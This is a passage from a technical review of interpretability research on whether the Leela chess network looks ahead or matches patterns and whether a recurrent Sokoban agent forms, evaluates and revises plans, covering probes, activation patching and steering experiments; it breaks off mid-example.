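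Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems, and it solved long mates more often than short ones. It forecast about a 40% chance that White would win in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. When White was far enough behind in material, the forecast dropped to zero, even on problems where Leela had picked the winning move.

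The result about length is weak evidence. As p.b. pointed out, the composer of a short problem has fewer moves in which to be clever, so short problems probably begin with more surprising moves. Puzzles from real games show the opposite trend. On these, the newer Leela network that Lin and colleagues studied becomes less accurate with every extra move, from 99.6% on mates in one to 70.7% on mates in five. Look-ahead would be expected to produce this trend, but pattern matching could too, because long combinations are rarer and harder to learn.

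The low forecasts are harder to explain away, and Jenner's reply was mostly about them. He suspected that many of the problems were simply too difficult, so that Leela got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. The weak-network filter on his own dataset was there to avoid such cases. He made several predictions that would test this explanation:

- The look-ahead experiments would show smaller effects on the composed problems.
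- The weak network would give the right first moves a fair amount of probability.
- Leela would be much less confident than on the Lichess puzzles.
- Leela would often go wrong later in the line, even after a correct first move.

p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network, but expected critics to complain that the filter had picked out exactly the puzzles that transformers are bad at.

p.b. and Jenner disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest, and neither believes that Leela runs a clean, general search. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, but conceded that the data also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner thought "ruled out" was too strong a conclusion to draw from such an unusual set of problems. But he found it quite plausible that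 look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its weights to store knowledge and patterns.

### Taking a pattern out of the training data

According to p.b., a clear answer would take either control over the training data or much more powerful interpretability methods. An earlier thought experiment of p.b.'s shows how control over the data might help. p.b. imagines training a network to predict both the best move in a position and whether the position contains a forced mate, with one tactical motif removed from the examples of forced mates but not from the examples of best moves. The network would still learn to play the motif. If it detects mates by following its own preferred moves and checking where they lead, it should detect mates that use this motif too. If it relies on patterns, it should miss them, because no example connected the motif with a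 forced mate.

Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow motif, and thought it might also pass for a broad one, such as all back-rank mates, if the two predictions shared most of their computation. A network could then pass without playing through any moves, so a failure would be more informative than a pass.

Another proposal was to retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. If Leela has a general procedure for following moves, it should transfer to helpmates, where knowledge of good attacking moves should be nearly useless. Jenner thought Leela would learn helpmates faster than a network trained from scratch, but mainly through something closer to pattern recognition. The experiment might therefore not settle the question, and p.b. also expected the result to be hard to interpret.

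The blocking bishop suggests a sharper test. Researchers could remove from the training data every position where a block defeats this kind of rook mate, but keep blocks in other settings. They could then check whether the trained network still gives the sacrifice a low probability when a block is available, and use activation patching to test whether that low probability depends on the blocking square. If both were true, a memorised exception could not be the explanation, because the network would never have seen one. A very general rule about blocks still could be, so the network's place on Jenner's spectrum would remain open.

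Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) came closest to running this kind of experiment in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a different network, with 270 million weights, to imitate Stockfish's best move in about 528 million positions. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network found the complete solution to 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles of the removed kind, compared with 58.8% of 1,000 familiar ones.

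That is a small loss on boards that were not in the network's training data. However, the filter removed unusual sets of pieces, not tactical patterns, so patterns learned on ordinary boards could carry over. An extra queen in the corner doesn't change how a knight sacrifice works, and the training data included plenty of sacrifices. On much stranger boards, with two to four white rooks, up to fifteen white knights and a lone black king, the network still made legal moves 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2.0% of the time. A procedure that tried out moves and looked for mate should have done better.

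### A mate in one

Lin and colleagues instead tried to read more of the computation. They traced the pathway behind a particular move in the newer Leela network by switching off one sparse feature at a time and recording how much the probability of that move changed. They kept the features with the largest effects, then connected two of them if switching off the earlier one changed the later one by more than a tenth.

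The main example is a position in which the network has a mate in one and does not play it. White's queen can give mate by capturing a pawn on h7, next to the black king, where a white bishop on d3 protects the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

The pathway for the mating move represents relevant facts about the position. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7 that the bishop controls h7. Blocking that information in all three lowers the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%, and subtracting the same features at double strength lowers it to 0.7%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook on f7 defends along its row. It is active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, but not on h7. Copying its activation onto h7, as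 if the rook defended the pawn there, lowers the probability of the mate to 9.3%.

White's own pawn on g2 seems to be part of the reason the network doesn't favour the mate more strongly, although the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Taking the pawn off the board raises the mate's probability to 91.7%, and leaving it there but switching off the feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that the pawn makes White's queen on h3 count as protected, and that this biases the network towards cautious moves. The intervention on the pawn feature is convincing, but the explanation is less so. When they directly steered the feature for queen exchanges, which is supposed to carry the effect, the mate gained only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 from switching off the pawn feature, so most of the effect must travel by some other route.

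The example counts against the idea that the network tries each legal move and checks for mate, because that procedure would have given the queen move nearly 100%. The network gets nearly all mates in one right, but it has no such check that reliably controls its output, even one move deep. The pathway contains facts about the current board, such as which piece controls or defends a square, and their combined weight was not quite enough for the network to choose the queen move.

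### Separate pathways and search

The features behind the network's first and second choices overlap by only about 7% on average. The overlap rises to 13.7% when both moves start with the same piece, and falls to 1.6% when the network gives one move a much higher probability than the other. In those high-confidence positions, Lin and colleagues found that switching off a feature changes later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but changes features in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. However, this sharpest separation comes from the least reliable comparison, because the second choice in these positions has a probability below 10% and the researchers warn that pathways for unlikely moves are noisier.

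Separate pathways could supply the several lines of play that search requires, and the network could compare them at the end, when it converts its scores into probabilities that add up to one. This would fit Cruz's evidence that Leela sometimes handles two continuations side by side. But a pathway is a line of play only if it represents later moves, and the pathway for the missed mate could work without representing them.

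Some other pathways do seem to involve future moves. In one position White threatens mate on h7, and the network, playing Black, moves a knight to defend that square. The information that the knight can defend h7 appears first on h7, and a feature in the last layer passes it to the knight's destination square. In another position, the pathway behind a strong knight sacrifice includes a plausible queen reply by the opponent. These are individual cases that the researchers chose and labelled. The sparse features also miss part of the computation, since they account for as little as about 60% of the variation in the output of some layers.

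The weak influence between pathways also makes the usual kind of search unlikely. A search program uses the results from one line to decide how much effort to spend on the next, and it can drop a move as soon as it finds a better one. If the two pathways hardly affect each other before the final scoring, the newer Leela network does little of this and instead evaluates its candidate moves independently, whether by looking ahead or by rules of thumb.

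### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Even if Leela looks ahead in many sharp positions, it may not act on the result. To test whether it does, Sandmann and colleagues read off a complete set of move probabilities after every layer (numbered 0 to 14). Their method, adapted from the logit lens, switches off everything the later layers would add, keeps the rescaling steps that this network needs, and passes the activations on all 64 squares to the usual move-scoring stage.

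The readouts play recognisable chess, and those from later layers play better. In a tournament between them, the readout after layer 10 reached a rating of 1082, the one after layer 13 reached 1670, and the full network reached 2268, so the last layer alone adds about 600 points.

Leela's choice of move does not improve steadily from layer to layer within a single position. In one mate in two that Leela solves, the winning knight sacrifice is the top move after layer 6. A losing queen check overtakes it after layer 9, the sacrifice leads again after layer 11, and a rook move overtakes it after layer 12. The sacrifice ends with a probability of 87.5%. Across 10,000 positions, the ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12.

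Sometimes the right move never regains the lead. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such cases, which they call forgotten puzzles, where the right first move is on top after some earlier layer but not at the output. In each puzzle, Leela assigns each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves are on the board, so it can handle the rest of the line. In one example, a rook sacrifice wins decisively. Its probability reaches 88% after layer 10 and is still 61% after layer 13, but it is only 12% at the output, where a harmless rook check leads with 40%.

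Most of the forgotten solutions are aggressive. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. The first move gives check in 77% of them and captures something in 78%. In 68% of the puzzles, Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor checks. About 46% of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

A correct move that leads in layer 4 and then drops out may not have come from any look-ahead. The early readouts play weakly and favor captures and checks, and the leading move changes often. With so many readouts per puzzle, some will land by chance on a solution that is a capture or check.

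### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

To address this worry, the researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again has an outsized effect. Cutting the single link in head L12H12 from that square to the first move's target lowers the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, as it does on solved puzzles. Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, though probes on an untrained network also do worse on the forgotten set. The usual signs of look-ahead are therefore present, though somewhat weaker.

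These signs alone do not show that look-ahead produced the correct answer in the earlier layers. A more direct test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching revealed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13, one layer before the end. The table gives the share of these puzzles in which each intervention displaced the correct move from first place.

| What the researchers cut | Right move loses the lead |
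|---|---|
| The look-ahead link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other link in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

The gaps between the look-ahead links and the controls are large enough to show that many of these late solutions depend on information about the third move. The true share could be higher than 44%, because the same information can reach the first move's square by other routes. Leela could also have solved a good part of the rest by rules of thumb. There is much less reason to think that Leela solved the puzzles in which the right move led only in early layers.

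In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads, and the final perceptron block then lowers its rank. Only the attention heads move information between squares, so the loss in these puzzles can't be caused by a failure to carry the rook's future move back to the present one.

### A late preference for safety

What does the last part of the network add? The quiet replacement moves suggested a preference for safe play, and the researchers measured it with terms from an old version of Stockfish, whose programmers wrote separate formulas for things like king safety and threats. For a term *c*, a layer's preference is the average change in *c* over all legal moves, weighted by the probability that the layer gives each move:

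*preference for c = Σ (probability of move m) × (c after m − c before m)*

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11 on, the preference shifts towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift makes Leela lose the solutions, the researchers computed the direction in its activations that most increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, using ordinary game positions instead of puzzles. They then subtracted that direction from every square after layer 13. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Its success rate on the general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random directions had no comparable effect.

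This is good evidence that a preference for safety stops Leela from playing many of these solutions, but weaker evidence that the steering uncovers answers Leela had already worked out. The same intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that *no* layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are usually bold moves, so steering Leela toward bold moves will help on puzzles even if it hasn't worked out the answer. The researchers also checked whether their terms simply stand for captures, checks and sacrifices. Terms closely associated with such moves did steer somewhat better, but the term for the opponent's threats worked better than its association with those moves would predict.

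Steering as early as layer 2 works nearly as well. In the puzzles it recovers, however, the right move gains little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log-odds comes in the last layer. The early steering therefore seems to help mainly by weakening the preference's effect on the solution in the last layer.

### Was the safe move what training asked for?

Leela was trained to match the results of a tree search. If that search also preferred the quiet moves, Leela would be doing what its training rewarded. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search with its original settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the training target would have favored the solution in nearly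 all of them.

The probabilities after layer 13 are closer to that target than the final ones in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 7.3% of the puzzles that Leela solves. The last layer's adjustment usually helps, as the 600 rating points also show, but it goes wrong in a minority of unusual positions. It looks like a rule that worked well in Leela's training games and carried over to positions where it doesn't apply.

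With its external search switched on, the engine recovers most of these solutions. It finds the right first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it examines up to 8 positions, 78.3% with up to 32 and 97.8% with up to 800. If the search instead takes its move probabilities from layer 13, the figure for 8 positions rises to 75.3%.

The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the steering and look-ahead tests on only one network. They also don't know how the last layer favors safer moves.

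### Two readings of the same forecast

Leela's forecast of the game's result is used as evidence in both debates, and the findings seem at first to conflict. p.b. found that the forecast stays low even when Leela picks the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela forecasts a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it picks.

The 40% and 30% figures are forecasts for the starting position, before any move is played. For the 97.0% figure, the researchers played each of the two moves on the board and ran Leela again on the new positions, in effect doing one step of search for it. The second forward pass has one less move to work out, so a good forecast there does not show that Leela predicted the win in the first pass.

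In the rook sacrifice described above, Leela's estimate of its chance of winning rises from 4.5% at the starting position to 97.9% after the sacrifice. Over all forgotten puzzles, the average rises from 21.6% to 75.6%. The low estimate at the starting position is consistent with the poor choice of move, and there is no sign that one part of Leela represents the position as won while another part fails to use that information. The earlier layers contain a high score for the right move and information about its follow-up, but these don't amount to a judgement that the position is won.

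The forecast for a position also turns out to be close to an average over what could happen next:

*chance of winning now ≈ Σ (probability of move m) × (chance of winning after m)*

For forgotten puzzles, the left side averages 21.6% and the right side 23.0%. For solved puzzles, the averages are further apart, at 63.0% and 70.4%. This suggests a less dramatic explanation of the results on the composed problems. Suppose Leela gives the winning move a probability of 45%, enough to make it the first choice, and forecasts an 85% chance of winning after it and 5% after anything else. The forecast for the starting position would then be 0.45 × 85 + 0.55 × 5, or 41%. A figure of around 40% on solved problems is therefore about what we would expect from a network that picks the right move without much confidence, as Jenner predicted. We cannot tell from this figure whether the 45% came from calculation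 or from a pattern.

On the Lichess puzzles, the forecasts for solved and forgotten positions are 41 points apart, while p.b. found a gap of about 10 points between solved and unsolved composed problems. Jenner's explanation implies a wider gap on the Lichess puzzles, since Leela is confident on the solved ones. But the comparison has the same weakness that p.b. identified in the composed problems. The two groups contain different positions, so part of the gap may simply come from which side has more pieces.

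## Does a Sokoban agent form plans, or only behave as if it did?

Leela chooses a move in one forward pass, so researchers can't give it more time on a hard position and check whether it does better. They can do this with a recurrent network. The one they have studied most closely plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which one early mistake can make the level unsolvable.

The player walks around a small grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, and this makes many mistakes permanent. To get a box out of a corner, the player would have to stand inside a wall. The player can slide a box along the outer wall but can never move it away from the wall. A box can also block a corridor that the player still needs to walk through.

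The DRC agent learns the game from rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and a small penalty for every step. The points for individual boxes can reward a wrong move, because the nearest target is sometimes the wrong place for a box.

The agent's network has three layers that each run three times per step, so it makes nine layer updates before each move. Each update changes the numbers on a square using the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, along with a summary of the whole board. The network then outputs a move and a forecast of its future reward. It has no explicit world model and is not trained to predict the board after a move.

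### Better with more time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the DRC agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They asked how to describe a network that imitated a planning program almost perfectly, and chose to judge their agent purely by its behaviour. In their view, an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time.

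The agent did well on all three. After training for a billion steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to run forward simulations and 57% for one built around a search tree. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate on new levels was 6.5 points lower than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one round per step, the gap was 33.5 points. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

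To test the effect of extra processing time, the researchers made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, those that a smaller trained agent had failed ten times in a row. A recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve with the extra steps.

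Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent for two billion steps and found that six thinking steps gave a similar gain of 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps, it pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. Much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding this greedy first push.

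### Walking in circles

The agent also seems to give itself extra time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a loop back to the same square without touching a box. These loops reduce its reward and change nothing on the board, so one would expect two billion steps of training to have removed them. They recorded 13,702 loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

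If the agent paces to gain time, extra time to think should make the pacing unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also waited until the agent was about to start a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it would have followed after the cycle for at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution.

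The original agent could not stand still, so the researchers trained new versions that could, with a penalty for standing still no larger than the penalty for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent did so, while the total number of steps it spent on cycles and standing still hardly changed. If the cycles were only an accidental habit, there would be no reason to expect the agent to replace them with standing still when that carried a smaller penalty. Some cycles may still be accidental, since about a quarter of the early ones remained even when the agent was given thinking steps.

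### What the behaviour leaves open

These results show that the agent computes something useful when it has more time, but the computation need not be a plan. At the start of a level, the agent's state contains nothing about the new board. The agent may need several rounds to work out facts about the current position, such as which targets it can reach or which boxes are stuck, and rules of thumb would work better once it had those facts. The network's layout makes this explanation more likely. Except through the summary of the whole board, information moves at most one square per layer update, so it can cross an 8-by-8 board in a straight line within a single step but may need longer to follow a winding corridor.

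The agent might likewise pace because it has learned to stay away from boxes until its activations stop changing much, without those activations representing any future move. Even the result with seven boxes is consistent with the agent applying rules of thumb to each box separately.

Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside. They trained their own DRC agent, which solves 97.3% of unseen levels, and searched its activations for plans.

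### An arrow on every square

The researchers guessed that the agent would represent a plan as a map of the board. They trained one probe to predict the direction in which a box will next leave a given square, and another to predict the direction from which the agent will next enter it. For both probes, the answer can also be "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to let it finish each level before labeling the board.

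The table gives macro F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for probes that read a single square and probes that read a 3-by-3 patch around it.

| What the probe reads | Agent's arrival, one square | Agent's arrival, 3-by-3 | Box push, one square | Box push, 3-by-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
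| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat. A probe given only the contents of one square, such as a box, cannot predict which way the box will move, and it scored zero on three of the four directions. The 3-by-3 baseline is a fairer comparison because its input includes adjacent walls, but it still performs far worse than a probe of the agent's activations. Using the larger patch improves the activation probe much less than it improves the baseline, which suggests that most of the information about a square's future is stored at that square.

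Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its next ten moves as an ordered list. Probes for these moves did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they read the whole board's activations at once and had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. If the agent has a plan, then, it consists of routes across the board, without a clear record of which route comes first.

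Taufeeque and colleagues found nearly the same map in their agent, on harder levels. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The two projects are not fully independent, since they share an author and the later version of Taufeeque's paper uses Bush's probe layout.

### How the routes develop

Good predictions could still be a by-product of something else, so Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board after each round of computation and watched them change. The arrows usually form paths from particular boxes to particular targets. The agent extends these paths a few squares at a time, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, until the two ends meet. It often does this in several parts of the board at once.

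The routes also change when they don't work. In one level, the plan first takes a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target, but the box would then cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few rounds, the route changes to a longer one that avoids the corridor. In another level, two boxes at first have routes to the same target. Only one of the boxes could go anywhere else, and its route then switches to a different target.

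The researchers also tested the agent in situations that never came up in training. When they added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the agent found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed to use it in three of the five levels they show. The agent still planned routes on boards from which they had removed its character, although some of these plans later faded.

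The agent's planned routes also improve on average when it has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and decoded its plan after each round. The macro F1 scores of the decoded plans rose steadily over the 15 rounds in every layer.

That score measures how well the early arrows match what the agent eventually does. It would rise if the plan were getting better, but also if the agent were merely settling on one course of action, good or bad. Improvement is the more natural reading because agents with extra time also solve more levels.

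The same probes help explain the pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps inside cycles with steps taken at the same point in other levels of the hard set. At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% elsewhere. During the cycle, the score rose by 0.96 points per step, versus 0.60 elsewhere, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, versus 1.37. The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces. However, a poor plan has more room to improve, so the worse starting point may partly explain the faster improvement.

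### Steering the agent the long way round

To test whether the arrows affect the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues edited them by steering. They took a probe's vector for the answer they wanted and added it to the activations on a square.

The experiment used two kinds of level, each with a short and a long route to the goal. In one, the agent has to walk to the part of the board that contains all the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets, and the choice of route is for the fourth box. There were 200 levels of each kind, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

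At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route. They also added a single arrow at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had passed. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
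|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% is better evidence than the 98.8%, the highest figure in the table. For the agent's own route, the five sets of random vectors averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one set must have succeeded on well over half of the levels. Almost any disturbance to the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. In the third layer, random vectors almost never moved a box onto the long route, so success there seems to depend on the content of the edit. The first layer gives the weakest evidence, with a gap of only about 25 points for boxes.

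When the researchers left out the "never" marks and kept only the arrow, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Much of the steering therefore works by blocking the short route. But the edit supplied only one arrow of the long route, and the plans decoded after four steps show that the agent filled in the rest.

It is also easier to make an agent choose worse than to make it choose better, because simply damaging it can make it choose worse. Bush and colleagues therefore made another 200 levels, in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target earns a point immediately but seals off another box and target at the far end. The agent solves most of these levels when it is given thinking steps, but none without them.

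Adding arrows to the plan could replace the thinking time. In some trials the added arrow showed the agent walking into the corridor, and in others it showed the box moving out of the way. Both kinds of arrow let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, but the effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow for the agent's path worked very well, while the arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. In the third layer, the box arrow was more effective. Random damage is very unlikely to produce correct solutions, so this is some of the best evidence that the agent uses its decoded plan.

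### Harder levels, weaker control

All of these interventions took place on handmade levels with two clear options. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on standard levels from the hard set, where they tried to change the direction of a move at thousands of points in ordinary play. Bush's simple addition was not enough to have an effect there, so they used a more precise edit:

*new activations = old activations + p × max(0, α − score) / (length of p)²*

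Here *p* is the probe's vector for the new direction, and the score is the product of *p* and the old activations. The edit raises the score to a chosen level α, or does nothing if the score is already that high. The researchers also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

Edits to a box's direction changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases, while edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1%. Bush and colleagues had found the opposite, that the agent's route was easier to change. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from small test levels that the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes and uses the arrows for its own path as secondary guidance. That would reconcile the results, because in Bush's walking levels the choice of path did not affect where any box went. The number of edits may also matter, since Bush and colleagues marked every square of the short route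 at every step.

Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a position from which it could not reach a target, and the agent seemed to resist these. The researchers therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. For boxes the figure was 82.5%. This does not by itself show that the agent avoids traps, because three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once in 87% of cases. The researchers also suggest that the agent may have resisted simply because they changed the plan on only one square, and the activations on other squares still contained the old plan.

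When the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. In a level with two equally good routes, the unedited agent went right for three steps, then turned back and went left. A single edit on the first step made it keep to one route.

### When the plans appear in training

If the agent uses its extra time to improve the arrows, they should appear in training at about the same point as the benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps of training, up to 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve with five thinking steps than without them.

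Copies of the agent saved during training gained reliably from thinking steps only once probes could decode their plans fairly well. The ability to improve a plan during thinking steps appeared at around the same time. This correlation is weak evidence of causation, because it comes from one training run and nearly everything about an agent improves early in training. It does show that the network's layout alone can't account for the probes' high scores at the end, since every copy had the same layout.

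### Other networks and another game

The DRC agent's grid of activations matches the board, which may make this kind of plan unusually easy for the agent to learn and for researchers to find. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet, a common type of network that has no memory from one step to the next. Probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path improved up to about the sixteenth. This would fit with the network first computing where the boxes should go and then how the agent should get to them.

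The interventions on the ResNet were less straightforward. Bush and colleagues had to multiply the vectors by four, and the edits worked very well in the first block, although probes decoded the plan more accurately from later blocks. To explain this, they propose that the network forms an initial plan at the start and then refines it, so an early change persists, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

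Taufeeque and colleagues also found plans in a ResNet they had trained. Their probe reached an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for their DRC agent. The ResNet has to compute its plans again at each step, so they did not improve from one step to the next, and it has nothing to gain from pacing. A network can therefore represent a long plan without being able to use extra time, and the behavioural test with thinking steps would not detect such a plan.

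The other check used Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues at first found little sign that the agent represented the concept that had worked in Sokoban, which was the direction from which the agent would next arrive at a square. After some experimenting, they got better results by limiting the concept to the next 16 steps. Some of the decoded paths led towards a power pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. The researchers call these results very preliminary. They ran no interventions and chose the second concept after seeing the first one fail, so the evidence for planning is much weaker in Mini PacMan than in Sokoban.

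### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The Sokoban agent clearly meets two of Bush's three conditions for planning, because it forms sequences of future actions and they influence what it does. The evidence for the third condition, that it evaluates plans by predicting their consequences, consists mainly of examples. The abandoned corridor, the two boxes with one target and the added walls all come from small sets of handmade levels, with five illustrations of each pattern. Nobody counted how often the agent corrects a bad plan in a random sample of levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found at least one level in which their agent keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

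Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor in levels where the tempting first push blocks the entrance. The agent solved at least half of the levels without thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed two steps to do so at 10 squares and three at 14. Each additional step, which is three rounds of computation, was enough for about four more squares. This fits the decoded plans, in which the agent's path grows back from the far end of the corridor and the plan for the first box changes when the path reaches the entrance.

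If the network only needed time to settle, the length of the corridor should matter less. A simple signal would also take longer to pass along a longer corridor, but it could travel faster than observed, since each step has nine layer updates and each update can carry information one square. The timing suggests that the agent extends a route bit by bit and changes its first push when the route turns out to conflict with that push. It is less clear whether this amounts to evaluating a plan. The agent may predict that the push would block the corridor, or one arrow may simply displace another that is incompatible with it. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how the weights change the arrows from one round to the next.

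The two teams also disagree about search. Bush and colleagues describe the agent's planning as closely resembling a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. They saw it replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held competing plans at the same time. A probe could read the agent's forecast of its total reward very accurately, but they could not find separate values for separate plans. The number of thinking steps the agent needed for a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it.

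Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "search". A program that grows paths from both ends until they meet is searching in the ordinary computer science sense, even if it never compares two complete solutions. A stricter sense requires comparing several plans, and the evidence that this agent does so is weaker than the evidence that it has a plan and follows it. The distinction also matters for whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out search in the stricter sense, since the agent could be comparing plans by a measure other than the reward forecast they looked for.

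## How does the Sokoban network build and revise a plan?

Probes can show which plan the Sokoban agent has at a given moment, but not how its weights turn one plan into the next. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this process for the DRC agent that the group had trained for its 2024 study. In that study, the group found no separate reward forecasts for separate plans, but in the 2025 paper they argue that the agent does compare routes, by the strength of the activations that represent them.

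### One direction per channel

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is the grid formed by one of these numbers across the whole board, so the agent's three layers have 96 channels in total. A probe combines all 32 numbers on a square, but the researchers examined the channels one by one and found that many have a simple meaning on their own.

Twenty of the channels represent the movements of boxes. For instance, a box-down channel is strongly active on a square if the agent will later push a box down from there. Ten more do the same for the agent's movements, and 29 mix several directions. These 59 channels, called path channels, hold the plan. Of the other 37, eight represent the agent's next move, eight mainly mark targets, and 21 have no label.

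The researchers labeled the channels by eye, which was not easy because some channels mark a planned move with a negative number and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. As a check, they tried to predict each channel's activations from a short list of facts. Predictions based on the current board had an average correlation of only 0.21 with the activations of the box-movement channels and 0.13 with those of the agent-movement channels. Adding the agent's future moves raised these correlations to 0.66 and 0.51. These channels therefore depend much more on the agent's future moves than on the current board, although much of their activity remains unexplained.

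### Growing a route from both ends

A layer updates a channel with kernels, which are 3-by-3 grids of weights. For each square, the layer multiplies the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours by the nine weights and adds up the results. The layer applies the same kernel at every square, so the network only has to learn a rule such as "after a push down, the box is one square lower" once.

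Routes begin with the encoder, the part of the network that reads the board. Its kernels start short segments at the agent, the boxes and the targets. In a box-down channel, they activate squares at and just below a box, and squares just above a target.

Extension kernels then lengthen these segments. If a box-down channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates the square below, where the box would land, and a backward kernel activates the square above, where the box could have come from. Other kernels make turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These turn kernels have smaller weights than the extension kernels, so a route normally continues straight until something stops it.

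Leaving out the split into layers and some internal switches, the rule for a box-down channel is roughly

*new "down" on a square = start signal + s × ("down" on the squares above and below) + t × ("left" or "right" where a turn would join) − obstacle signal − k × (other directions on the same square)*

where *s*, *t* and *k* are positive and *s* is larger than *t*.

Suppose a box on square A has to reach a target on square I, and the middle square is a wall:

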